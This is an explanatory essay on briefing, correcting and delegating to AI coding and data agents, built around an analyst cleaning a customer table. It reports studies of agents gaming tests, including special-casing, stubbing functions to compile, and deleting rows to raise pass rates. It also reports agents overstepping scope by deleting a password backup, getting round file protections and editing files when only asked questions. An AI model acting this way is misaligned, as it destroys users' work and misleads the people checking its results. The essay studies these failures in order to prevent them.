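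Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna et al., 2020) describes a simulated robot that was meant to stack a red block on a blue one. Researchers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to flip the block over instead. When a system exploits a reward or a test score in this way, researchers often call it reward hacking. This can happen without any intent to deceive if the objective leaves out something people care about.

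An early sign of over-optimisation in a plan is a step that changes the thing being measured in the easiest possible way, such as "remove invalid rows". In an action log, the sign is a command that deletes data, loosens a check or edits a test. In a partial result, it is a sudden improvement in the measure along with a change in something that should have stayed the same. Removing invalid rows, for example, makes the pass rate jump and the row count fall.

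Reviewers are especially likely to miss over-optimisation in a final review, because they tend to look at the same measure the agent has been trying to improve. The analyst sees that every check passes and concludes that the clean-up went well. A better test would use something the brief didn't mention, such as the number of rows before and after, or the records of ten customers the analyst knows.

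The correction should restore what the agent sacrificed and replace the target: "Put back all the rows you deleted. A failed check doesn't mean the customer isn't real. Fix obvious typos in addresses, move anything you can't fix to a separate table, and tell me how many rows are in each." Asking the agent to "be more careful with the checks" would leave the old target in place.

### How often agents game tests or go beyond the request

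Programmers often give an agent a set of automatic tests, which serve the same purpose as the analyst's validation check. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small parser to an entire operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature by itself, but not the tests that combined those features, as real use would. All the frontier agents scored near the maximum on the visible tests but lower on the hidden ones, and the gap was wider for smaller models. An agent may have written fragile code and stopped once the visible tests passed, so the gap doesn't show that it was trying to cheat. Either way, a person relying on the visible tests could accept software that fails when its features are used together.

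A more direct form of gaming is special-casing, in which the agent writes code that detects a particular test and returns the expected answer. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a way to detect it. Each programming problem has one visible test with a wrong expected value, so a correct program must fail that test. The instructions explicitly forbid special-casing, so a program that passes every visible test is suspicious. Similarly, if a few rows in the analyst's table contain errors that nobody could repair from the available records, a perfect pass rate may be a sign of gaming.

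*EvilGenie* (2025) reports that all three proprietary coding agents it examined gamed tests, and that gaming was much more common on ambiguous problems than on clear ones. This matters for underspecified goals because they give the agent less guidance apart from the test. The rate fell over time among Anthropic's reasoning models, although the study couldn't rule out that gaming had moved to harder tasks. Asking the agent to write more tests doesn't fully solve the problem because, as Wang and colleagues point out, tests aren't independent evidence when the same AI system writes both the tests and the code.

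Agents can also take an instruction too far when no score is involved. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, asked agents to tidy a folder of five files. Two were rubbish, but another was a backup holding the only copy of some important passwords. Three of the four agent products deleted the backup. Across 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, three products acted outside the permitted scope in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model. The fourth, OpenHands, which normally asks before continuing, did so in 0.2% to 4.5%.

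When the brief spelled out what Claude Code had permission to do, the agent never went beyond that scope in the paired scenarios. When Qu and colleagues removed that passage and changed nothing else, the agent overstepped in 17.1% of them. These rates probably overstate how often agents do this in ordinary work, because the researchers designed the scenarios to contain traps and switched off the products' permission checks. The difference between the two versions of the brief is more informative than the rates themselves, and it suggests that it is worth including a sentence or two about scope.

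Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested three newer models. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off partway through and had another model continue it in the user's place. In one version, this simulated user only asked questions, such as why some code was slow. The agents should have answered without changing anything, but Kimi K3 changed files in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one case, a user asked how feasible something was, and DeepSeek replied, "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally."

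These counts include harmless edits. A person who checked a sample disagreed with the automatic judge over changes that affected only comments or documents. If those changes don't matter, only about 55% of the flagged cases were real. Lim and Neo also scored each run overall from 1 to 10 for how far the agent exceeded its instructions, and about seven in ten runs received the lowest score. Serious overreach is unusual, but a person who asks many questions during a task should expect an occasional unrequested edit.

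In another version, the agent needed to change a file that was protected against editing. Without a written rule about such files, all three models got round the protection in at least 87 of 100 sessions, possibly because they took it for a fault that needed fixing. After Lim and Neo added a rule against this, the count fell to zero for GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro and to 13 for Kimi K3. Since Kimi K3 still broke the rule in some sessions, the person needs to check that an agent follows a limit even after stating it.

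When an agent responds to a question by making an edit, it has partly misunderstood the person. In one session that Tang and colleagues studied, a developer asked why the second slide of a presentation was in landscape format. The agent took this as a complaint and changed the document's proportions, but the developer wanted every slide in landscape. In about 39% of the episodes in which an agent exceeded its task, it also misread the developer's intention. Adding "Just explain, don't change anything" to the question prevents both the misreading and the unrequested edit.

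### When a correction causes the problem

An agent can over-optimise for a correction. Suppose it writes a two-page summary for the analyst's manager and the analyst replies, "Make it shorter." Because the request mentions only length, the agent may cut the definition of "active" and the list of doubtful cases, which are long and look like details. The summary is then shorter and easier to read, but the manager can't tell what the number means.

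Feedback can also lead an agent to do more than the task requires. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a system in which one model reviews another's plan. The task was to add one option to astronomy software, and an agent without a reviewer did this in 24 lines and passed the hidden tests. In the reviewed run, the reviewer asked during planning, "what if the user calls read() separately?" The agent treated the question as a requirement. It added a function nobody had requested and removed a setting that other code needed, and its 32-line version failed. A person thinking aloud could have the same effect.

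The analyst can reduce the risk by naming what a correction shouldn't affect.

| What the analyst writes | What might go wrong | Safer wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Free trials should not be in here." | The agent drops everyone who ever had a trial, including people who now pay | "Leave out customers who are on a free trial now. Keep anyone who started on one and now pays." |
| "Make it shorter." | The agent cuts the definition and the doubtful cases | "Cut this to half a page. Keep the definition of 'active' and the doubtful cases. The background can go." |
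| "Why are there two entries for Acme?" | The agent merges them, along with other firms that look similar | "Why are there two entries for Acme? Just explain, don't change anything." |
| "Three offices of one firm are one customer." | The agent deletes two of the office records | "Count three offices of one firm as one customer, but keep all three records." |

### How often people push back

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the best picture of how people correct agents in everyday work. Its sessions come from developers who installed an Entire.io tool that records their conversations with coding agents and links them to the code they keep. The September 2026 release contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories, with over 229,000 user messages. About 69% of the sessions involve Claude Code.

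A language model classified each message, using the conversation before it as context, as pushback or not, and sorted the pushback into three types. In a correction, the user supplies missing information or changes the direction of the work, for example by pointing out that the agent overlooked a useful data field. In a rejection, the user refuses or undoes the work without saying what would be better. In a failure report, the user says that the result doesn't work. The rest of this discussion uses "correction" more broadly, to include messages such as "it still crashes".

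In Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%, which together make up about half of all turns. They pushed back about as often when the agent wrote almost all of the code as when they wrote more of it themselves. Messages about visual interfaces had one of the highest pushback rates, at 74%. This fits the idea that people recognise some requirements only when they see a result, although one group of debugging tasks had the same rate.

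The 45.7% is not an error rate, because it includes users who changed their minds and leaves out faults that nobody noticed. Over-optimisation is probably under-represented, since a result that passes every check gives the user little reason to complain.

Baumann and colleagues conclude that people often redirect an agent just before it starts changing code. In 14.7% of the cases where a user stopped the agent partway through a turn, its last action was moving from planning to carrying out the plan, a step that makes up only 0.1% of all the agents' actions. Claude Code normally asks for approval at this point, so some of these interruptions may be refusals. Either way, they show that people read plans and use them to catch problems early.

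Baumann and colleagues also sorted sessions by the user's behaviour. "Expert nitpickers" keep a stable goal and correct the details of how the agent carries it out. "Vague requesters" give a loose brief and leave most decisions to the agent. "Mind changers" change the goal itself, like the user who first wanted to hide a command and then decided to remove it. Expert nitpickers were the most common type. They accounted for 36.7% of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code. Mind changers accounted for 4.6% of those sessions and 8.0% of other sessions.

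This doesn't necessarily count against the idea that people work out their goals during a task, because the categories don't separate a detail the user had in mind all along from one they settled on after seeing a draft. An analyst who decides halfway through to treat three offices as one customer would probably count as a nitpicker. Judging by the figures, though, people usually refine a goal rather than replace it.

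The developers behind these numbers volunteered to publish their sessions and were working on public code, so they may differ from people working inside companies or on other kinds of tasks. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository, and sessions in which the user completely abandoned the agent's work may be missing. The labels are also imperfect. In a test on 100 messages, the model agreed with human experts 67% of the time when choosing between the three types of pushback and none, and 79% of the time when only detecting pushback. For user types, the figure was 69%. The other studies of real sessions are not fully independent, because Tang and colleagues included 5,785 sessions from an earlier release and Lim and Neo took their starting points from SWE-chat.

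### Correcting a little at a time

A person who finds several faults can send them all in one message or correct them one at a time. Correcting them one at a time means changing one thing, explaining why, saying what must stay the same, and checking the result before moving on.

The analyst should deal with the deletions first, because the rows may become harder to recover as the agent continues. Next, the analyst should settle what "active" means, since the count depends on it. Then the agent can merge the duplicate firms. The wording of the summary should wait until the end, because edits to it are wasted if the number is wrong.

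Changing one thing at a time lets the analyst see what each correction did. If they ask for a new definition and for duplicates to be merged in the same request, and the count falls by 900, they can't tell how much of the drop comes from each change. If merging alone removes 600 customers from a table with only a few dozen obvious duplicates, the merging has gone wrong. A single correction can still cover many edits, such as fixing 20 misspelt cities with the same cause.

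When the analyst gives a reason for an instruction, the agent can apply that reason to other cases, as with the real customer whose address had a typo. The analyst can then check whether the agent has done so. If the analyst writes "Don't count Acme, because they stopped paying in March" and the agent removes only Acme, without looking for other customers who have stopped paying, it has misunderstood the instruction.

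Saying what must stay the same guards against the side effects in the table above, but the limit can be too strict. *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026) discusses agents that may edit only certain files and then find that a correct solution requires changing another. Enforcing the limit strictly blocks the solution, but the limit is pointless if the agent ignores it. One option the paper considers is for the agent to request an extension. The analyst can build this into a correction: "Change only the definition of 'active'. If that means changing anything else, tell me before you do it."

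When the agent has finished, the analyst should look at the work itself, because the agent's report may be wrong. A good check covers one thing that should have changed and one that shouldn't. Under the new definition, a firm that pays but rarely logs in should appear in the list, and the table should have the same number of rows as before.

### When to drop the plan

Small corrections aren't enough when most of the work depends on a mistake. If the agent built the whole customer table from last year's export, the analyst could go on correcting individual rows indefinitely. The analyst should instead tell the agent to start again from the current records.

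A repeated correction is another sign. Baumann and colleagues describe an agent that kept changing the wrong setting of an animation, despite several corrections from the user, because it never checked its assumption about which setting mattered. Repeating the correction a third time is unlikely to help. The analyst could ask the agent what it is assuming and how it could test that, or stop the attempt. Anthropic's *Best practices* recommends starting a fresh session after more than two corrections on the same issue, because failed attempts fill the context.

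The person may also have changed the goal so much that the old plan no longer fits. If the analyst decides that the company really needs to know which customers are likely to leave, a carefully corrected count is the wrong starting point. Some of the work, such as the merged records, may still be useful, and the analyst should state in the new brief which parts to keep.

Among the episodes that Tang and colleagues could follow to a resolution, developers were most likely to take over when the agent had done more than they asked, doing so in about 13% of those cases. Tang and colleagues suggest that clicking "undo" takes less effort than explaining what to reverse. Undoing works only if a saved version exists, so the analyst should ask for a copy of the table before the agent changes anything.

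Before starting again, the analyst should put what they have learned into a new brief: "Count customers who paid in the last billing period. Treat offices of one firm as one customer, but keep their separate records. Merge duplicates only when registration numbers match. Don't delete any rows; move doubtful ones to a separate table. Show me the first 50 results before you continue."

A new session without such a brief may repeat the old faults. Tang and colleagues found that when a developer objected to something in one session, the chance of an objection in the next session on the same project was 52%, compared with 34% otherwise. Some of that difference probably reflects harder projects and more demanding developers, but a new session also lacks the earlier corrections unless someone has written them down.

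## The case for delegating early

By the end of a failed session, the analyst has a much better brief than they started with. Some supporters of early delegation conclude that the analyst should have worked out the requirements first, written them into a specification and then let the agent run. Others think the short brief was good enough, because agents are cheap to run and the analyst could have waited for the finished table, changed a sentence of the brief and run the whole task again.

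Both groups want to save the person's attention. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that built a product of about a million lines of code without writing any by hand, and calls human time and attention the team's "one truly scarce resource". Single runs of the agent regularly lasted more than six hours, often while the engineers slept. Someone who steers has to be awake and can follow only a few agents, whereas someone who delegates can start ten tasks in the evening and read the results in the morning. Agents also tend to do better when they receive all the requirements at once than one at a time, so it makes sense for the person to write down what they already know at the start.

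### Agreeing on the task before work starts

In the first approach, the person does most of their work before the agent changes anything. One method is to have the agent propose a plan for the user to approve. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*, the Codex team did this because they found that users often couldn't specify complex tasks precisely in advance.

The agent can also work out the requirements by questioning the person. In *Crafting an agent team that still includes me*, Seroter gives a prompt for building a hotel booking site this way. The agent asks him one question at a time, then proposes two to four stages of work. Once he approves the plan, it writes the agreed specification to a file that the other agents must read before they start. Seroter still reviews each stage and answers questions about the design, because he enjoys the work and doesn't trust an agent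 to do everything he wants.

He delegated the next job completely. He wanted the site to run in containers, which are self-contained packages of software, and told the agent to keep working until the containers started and the two halves of the site could communicate. He had no opinion on how the agent did this, and the agent could check the result itself.

An acceptance test is a check that the finished work must pass. It lets the agent find many of its own mistakes without supervision. Agents sometimes game the tests they can see, so the analyst should keep a few checks out of the specification and apply them at the end.

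More detailed instructions don't always help. Lopopolo's team first put all its guidance in one large instruction file. The file left less room for the task, and the agent missed important constraints or optimised for the wrong ones. The file also went out of date. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to other documents, and turned important rules into automatic checks whose error messages include instructions for fixing the problem. Yang and colleagues found that performance fell as prompts included more requirements, which suggests that the problem wasn't limited to one team.

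### A specification for the customer table

With everything they know by now, the analyst might write:

> The finance director will tell the board how many active customers there were at the end of September and compare that with June. An active customer paid for a subscription in the last billing period. Leave out anyone who has cancelled or is now on a free trial, but keep anyone who started on a trial and now pays. Count several offices of one firm as one customer, but keep a record for each office. Use the payments table for payments and the current customer table for everything else. Ignore log-in dates and last year's export. Work on a copy, merge records with matching company registration numbers, and fix obvious typos in addresses. If a row fails the validation check and you can't fix it, move it to a separate table. Don't delete any rows. If these rules don't settle whether to count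 a customer, leave them out of the total and list them with the reason. Don't wait for me. Give me the total, a list of the customers in it with their last payment dates, the list of doubtful cases, and half a page for the finance director that includes the definition of an active customer. Check that every customer in the total has a payment in the last billing period, that no firm counts twice, and that every row of the original table is in the cleaned table, the separate table or a list of merged records. Acme should appear once. Northgate, which pays but rarely logs in, should appear, and Hollis, which cancelled in spring, should not.

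This is about 260 words, and the original brief had 14. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (Petridis, Liu and colleagues, 2026), professionals had 20 minutes to write a specification for an AI system and averaged 346 words. At that pace, the analyst would need about 15 minutes. They would also have to find out which table records payments, whether the company already has a definition, and which customers make good tests, which could easily take longer than the writing.

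The analyst couldn't have written all of it on the first day, because the rules about free trials, regional offices and last year's export came from seeing the agent make mistakes. A careful analyst might have found these problems by reading the records for an hour, but that reading is part of the job they wanted to hand over.

Even this version contains a mistake. Offices of one firm often share its registration number, so the merging rule would combine the office records that the analyst wants to keep. The total would still be right, because the offices count as one customer, and the merged rows would appear in the list of merged records. Every test would therefore pass, and the analyst might not notice the mistake until someone needed a regional office's address. Requiring the addresses to match too would prevent this, but the analyst would have to notice the problem first.

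### What people write for an agent and for a colleague

Petridis and colleagues at Google DeepMind recruited 16 engineers, researchers and designers from their own institution, all with extensive experience using long-running AI tools. Each participant chose a project that would take a few months and described it twice, once for a new human colleague and once for an AI system, with 20 minutes for each version.

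The versions for a colleague averaged 175 words, about half the length of those for the AI. They tended to explain why the project mattered, suggest some directions and leave the rest open. Petridis and colleagues compare these versions to handing someone a compass and the AI versions to laying railway tracks. All 16 participants were more prescriptive with the AI about what to produce. Half told it which sources to use, and about half told it when to stop and report.

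One participant was planning a home renovation in San Francisco. He listed sources in his instructions for the AI: the city's building and planning departments, recent renovations in the neighbourhood and posts by people who had been through the process. He omitted the list from his instructions for a human expert because he would expect anyone worth hiring to know where to look. Another participant worried that an AI told only to "use a database" would choose a powerful system that was hard to maintain, while a human colleague would work out that the project needed a simple one.

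The extra words mostly stand in for things people expect a colleague to bring, such as knowledge of the field, a sense of priorities and a willingness to question a bad instruction. Having to write them makes delegating to an agent more work than delegating to a colleague, and it may also lead people to write the wrong things. One participant's version for the AI left out the explanation of why writers needed his script-writing tool and added a list of outputs. An agent could have used that explanation to decide what to do in cases the list didn't cover.

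The study only partially supports writing a specification and then letting the agent run. Many participants wrote long specifications because they expected the agent to go ahead without checking with them, and they built in pauses to redirect it. One told the AI to report daily and promised "steering and feedback". He compared instructing a slow agent to controlling a rover on Mars, where a wrong command takes many minutes to show its effect. Another disliked how final a long specification felt and wanted to adjust the plan as results came in.

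The study shows what people believed about AI, not whether longer instructions produced better work, because no agent carried out any of the specifications. It is also small, and the participants had models such as Claude 3.7 and GPT-5 in mind. Petridis and colleagues expect people to need less step-by-step detail as models improve.

They also suggest a test run, in which the agent first completes a small version of the whole task. The analyst's agent could process 100 customers, including a firm with several offices, which would probably expose the problem with the merging rule. The analyst could then correct the specification before the full run. After this one early check-in, the analyst can leave the agent alone.

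### Running the task again

The second approach accepts that the first brief will be incomplete. OpenAI's Symphony, a system for coordinating coding agents, is a strong example. InfoQ's *OpenAI Open-Sources Symphony, a SPEC.md for Autonomous Coding Agent Orchestration* (2026) reports that engineers had been opening a few sessions each, assigning tasks, reviewing results and steering the agents, and their attention became the bottleneck. Symphony gives each task on a project board its own agent, and a person reviews the result when the agent has finished. OpenAI argues that each change seems to take less effort once engineers stop supervising sessions, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI releases Symphony to automate Codex work through Linear*. This makes it easier to throw away a bad result and try again.

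With a fresh run, the analyst doesn't have to explain what to undo, and the context window no longer contains the failed attempts. But the new run may get something wrong that the first run got right, so the analyst has to check everything again.

The person can also start several attempts at once. If each has an independent chance *q* of being acceptable, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts is acceptable is:

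1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *q* at 0.3, four independent attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds from 30% to about 76%. But attempts from the same brief are rarely independent. If the layout of the records leads every agent to count log-ins, the analyst will get the same misunderstanding four times. Parallel attempts are more useful when they differ. If three runs find about 4,200 customers and one finds 3,600, the analyst has a reason to check what the fourth counted, and may discover a question they hadn't considered.

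Someone then has to choose between the results, and that choice can make over-optimisation worse. An analyst who picks the table with the highest pass rate on the validation check may pick the one whose agent deleted the most records of real customers.

One participant in Petridis and colleagues' study planned to have pairs of agents compete to produce the output she would prefer, on the assumption that "these agents are free and their time is free". Petridis and colleagues point out that employees of a large technology company rarely see the cost of computing. Even when that cost is low, rerunning a task is practical only if the person can review the result quickly and nothing irreversible has happened. The analyst can discard a bad table but can't take back an email that the agent has already sent to every "inactive" customer.

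Lopopolo makes a related argument about accepting code. When agents produce work much faster than people can inspect it, he writes, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". His team therefore requires few checks before agents merge changes, and human review is optional. The team merged about 1,500 sets of changes in five months and estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long. For a time, though, the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor code, until they automated much of that work. Lopopolo says the approach would be irresponsible where agents produce less, and warns against assuming that it will work elsewhere without similar investment.

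The results reported for Symphony are harder to interpret. OpenAI announced that some internal teams merged six times as many changes in the first three weeks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says human attention is the bottleneck*. But OpenAI sells the agent and reported results for only some teams, and a count of merged changes doesn't show how many of those changes people wanted or how many needed fixing later.

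### The argument from progress

Supporters of early delegation expect their case to get stronger as agents improve. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Baumann and colleagues cite an estimate of 12 hours for coding tasks. METR has since estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is near the limit of what its current tasks can measure. METR scores its tasks against a fixed standard, so these figures measure how well agents pursue a settled goal.

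People also let agents write more of their code. In 41% of the sessions that Baumann and colleagues analysed, the agent wrote at least 99% of the code the developer committed (saved to the project). The share rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. This looks like a move towards early delegation, though it doesn't measure how closely developers followed the work. The pushback rates suggest that these developers were still checking it. Turns in Claude Code were also short, with a median of about 20 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than 55 minutes.

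Sessions in which agents wrote nearly all the code also cost more, with a median of $2.71 per 100 committed lines, compared with $0.92 when the person and the agent both wrote code. A security scanner found about three times as many new vulnerabilities per line. Developers may use agents differently for different projects, so handing over the writing may not have caused these problems, but the comparison doesn't support the idea that doing so is already more efficient.

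The most striking case is the port of Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) explains how he used agents to translate more than 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. The work took 11 days, with up to 64 agents running at once, and cost about $165,000 at standard prices. He estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model, but Willison (2026) provides some outside confirmation. He inspected his copy of Claude Code and found signs that it already ran on the Rust version of Bun.

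Projects like this also make some decisions easier to reverse. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who concluded from the port that the choice of programming language no longer locks a team in, because the team can switch in a week or two. If that is right, people have less reason to settle such choices carefully before they delegate.

Sumner prepared much as a supporter of written specifications would. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. He then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files before running it on the rest. Two other agents, told to look for faults, reviewed each agent's code. The new version had to pass a test suite with more than a million checks before he accepted it.

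But Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output, looking for problems and having Claude change the process. When he asked for every part of the program to compile, some agents over-optimised for this by replacing faulty functions with empty stand-ins, which would let the program compile without doing its job. He added a rule telling the reviewers to reject code that needed a long comment to justify a workaround, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours. He steered the agents by correcting the instructions for all of them instead of correcting each one.

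The goal was also unusually clear, because the new program had to behave like the old one. Even so, the port introduced 19 known faults, all of which the team later fixed. In one, an agent had left a temporary value where a larger one belonged, which cut the number of long file names the program could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects reached that limit. The complete test suite had passed despite this fault.

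### Decisions that nobody has made

Suppose a future agent could carry out the analyst's specification without mistakes. The finance director wants to compare September with June, but the company counted log-ins in June rather than payments. The agent could recount June using payments, recount September using log-ins, or give both figures with a warning. The specification doesn't say which to do, because the analyst didn't know how the June figure was calculated. A more capable agent would make fewer mistakes in following a specification, but a person would still have to make the decisions it leaves open.

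One of Petridis and colleagues' participants said that people often "don't necessarily have a clear picture" of what they want. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on OpenAI's approach published at martinfowler.com, argues that rules and automatic checks can capture only part of what an experienced developer contributes. It recommends directing human input to where it matters most, without necessarily trying to eliminate it.

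Supporters of early delegation reply that stronger models also guess people's intentions better. This is a good answer for requirements that the person has but hasn't stated, and for some decisions the person hasn't made. An experienced assistant might know that the director always wants comparable figures, and recount June without asking. The director never decided on a recount, but the assistant correctly predicted that she would have. An agent with access to her earlier reports could do the same.

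An agent needs evidence about the person to make such a prediction. Lopopolo notes that an agent can't use information in a chat thread or someone's head if it can't see it. Organisations can partly solve this by writing more down. The regional offices are a harder case because the analyst's answer may depend on which table the analyst sees first, in which case the agent has no settled preference to predict.

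Even when the agent guesses correctly, the person may still have work to do. The finance director has to defend the number to the board, so she needs to know that the agent recounted June and why. Better guesses should mean fewer corrections, but someone still has to find and accept the agent's choices. An analyst who delegates early can ask for a list of those choices with the finished result, ordered by how much each one changes the total.

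If improvements in agents alone were making steering unnecessary, people should be interrupting them less. Baumann and colleagues found no clear sign of this over eight months in which developers handed more of their coding to agents. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because people may have given better agents harder tasks and found just as much to correct.

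## The case for leaving it to the agent to ask

An analyst who delegates early finds out what the agent decided only after the work is over, while one who steers has to look for those decisions along the way. A third group would have the agent look for them instead. The agent has read both the brief and the records, so it should be well placed to see where the brief doesn't settle what to do. It can ask about those points, and the person can work on something else until it does.

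With the customer table, the agent might find both a column of log-in dates and a table of payments. It counts customers each way, gets 4,200 from one and 3,600 from the other, and asks which number the analyst wants. The analyst can answer in a few words without reading a plan or an action log. Someone who checks in now and then could easily miss the moment when the agent chose a column, but the agent is there for every step. This works only if the agent notices that it is guessing and the analyst knows the answer.

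### What a question is worth

The usual rule for when to ask goes back to LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email program Outlook. Horvitz described LookOut in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the software can take the next step. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to arrange a meeting. It could then fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

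Horvitz compared these options by their expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. If *p* is the probability that the user wants an appointment, the expected utility of acting is:

EU(act) = *p* × *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, not wanted)

The same formula applies to asking and to doing nothing, with different values of *u*. Asking is a little worse than making an appointment the user wants, but less annoying than making one they don't want. LookOut therefore did nothing when *p* was low, asked when it was in the middle and acted when it was high. These thresholds could change with the situation. An unwanted appointment is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, so *p* should be higher before the software acts.

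An agent in the middle of a task can't choose to do nothing, so it has to decide between asking and acting. Let *p* now be the probability that its likeliest reading is right, *R* the cost of rework if that reading is wrong, and *Q* the cost of the question. If the answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when:

(1 − *p*) × *R* > *Q*

After the analyst's remark about free trials, the agent was 69% confident that "active" meant paying. Acting on that reading would be wrong about 31% of the time. If a mistake means 30 minutes of rework, the expected loss is about 9 minutes, so a question that takes 2 minutes is worth asking. If the rework takes only 5 minutes, the expected loss is about a minute and a half, and the agent should go ahead. The agent needs to be at least 93% sure before acting in the first case, but only 60% sure in the second.

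A rule such as "ask whenever you are less than 80% sure" would interrupt the analyst in both cases. Dong, Hu and colleagues (*Value of Information*, 2026) object to such thresholds because someone has to tune them for each task. Their agents weigh the expected benefit of a question against the effort it requires of the user. In tests on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned thresholds.

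The hard part in practice is deciding which losses to count. If the agent redoes 30 minutes of work while the analyst is busy elsewhere, the analyst loses only the time it takes to spot the mistake and explain it. Agents that are cheap to run therefore weaken the case for asking, just as they weaken the case for steering. But a wrong number that reaches the board does far more harm than the rework. Asking also means waiting for an answer, which may take an hour if the analyst is in a meeting.

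Questions also differ in how much uncertainty they remove. Suppose the agent asks, "Should I count a firm that logs in but has stopped paying?" If the analyst says no, that rules out the log-in reading, which was already unlikely, but the agent still can't choose between "paying" and "both". If a wrong guess means 30 minutes of rework, this question reduces the expected loss by less than 3 minutes. The agent could instead ask, "Should I count a firm that pays but hasn't logged in for months?" This separates the two most likely readings and reduces the expected loss by about 7 minutes, and the analyst can answer it just as quickly.

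*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) scores questions similarly, by how far the answer shifts the model's probabilities towards the user's true goal. Computing the score requires knowing that goal, so researchers can do it in a test task but an agent can't do it at work. The score can help teach an agent what a good question looks like, but the agent still has to judge for itself whether to ask one.

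### Carrying on without an answer

An agent that stops to ask about every doubt can waste more time than its wrong guesses would. One of Horvitz's principles is that when software is unsure, it should do less but do it correctly. When LookOut couldn't work out the day and time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and left the rest to the user.

The analyst's agent could state its assumption and continue: "I'm counting firms that paid in the last billing period, even if they haven't logged in. Tell me if that's wrong." If the analyst objects after five minutes, the agent loses only five minutes of work, and if the analyst never reads the message, the result is the same as if the agent had guessed without saying so.

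The agent could also do the reversible work first. Until it knows what "active" means, it can fix typos in a copy of the table, list possible duplicates, and add a column for each definition so that the analyst can switch between them later. It shouldn't archive or email the "inactive" customers yet, because both steps depend on the answer and sending an email can't be undone.

For small choices, such as whether to write "Ltd" or "Limited", a log that the analyst reads at the end is usually enough. A log is a poor place for the definition of a customer, because the analyst would read it only after the agent had used that definition everywhere.

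An interface can also show an agent's uncertainty without sending a message. Bansal and colleagues mention an earlier system whose display changed colour gradually to show its estimate of how well it had understood the user. This doesn't interrupt the user, but it only works if they are looking, so it is an aid to steering rather than a way for the agent to ask.

Anthropic acknowledges in its January 2026 constitution for Claude that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task. It wants Claude to look for ways round this, such as asking a question while continuing to work or keeping its choices clear and reversible, and to take special care before destructive actions. Since 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec has put more weight on agreeing a scope of autonomy, which covers the sub-goals an agent may pursue and the side effects it may cause. Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement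 during the task, while OpenAI relies more on limits that the person can inspect beforehand. Either approach should lead the agent to ask before deleting the analyst's rows but, like approval, would do little about the wrong count.

### Whether agents ask

Experiments suggest that agents do much better when they get answers to their questions, but that they are bad at asking. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o shorten the complete descriptions of 500 software issues. A simulated user answered agents' questions using the complete description. When the prompt required agents to ask questions, they solved up to 74% more issues than with the short version alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with complete descriptions, while Llama 3.1 reached only 54%.

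In a separate test, the agents received either the complete or the short description of each issue, with a note that they could ask if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the short descriptions. When the prompt said that questions were critical to success, it failed to ask about only 18% and asked needlessly about 3% of the complete ones. With the same prompt, the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked about nearly all the short descriptions, but also about 36% of the complete ones. Qwen 3 Coder never asked with any prompt. Encouraging questions in the brief may therefore help a lot or not at all, depending on the model.

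Vijayvargiya and colleagues looked for questions only in the first three steps, and their short descriptions obviously lacked detail. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested newer models on gaps that mostly emerge during the work. They wrote 300 tasks, half programming and half database queries, and hid three to five gaps in each. One database task is to count the "quick pit stops" in motor racing, without a definition of "quick". Other tasks contain contradictory instructions. The agent could ask a simulated person questions, and the person supplied the missing detail only if the question was about one of the gaps. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

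| Model | Queries, nothing missing | Queries, agent has to ask | Programming, nothing missing | Programming, agent has to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

These figures exaggerate the problem in ordinary work, because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could hardly ever pass without asking. An agent also had to resolve every gap to pass. If it had an independent 80% chance of finding each of four gaps, it would find all four only about 41% of the time. The models' rates for individual gaps were much lower than 80%. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks and 35% in the programming tasks, and GPT-5.4 asked about 23% and 27%.

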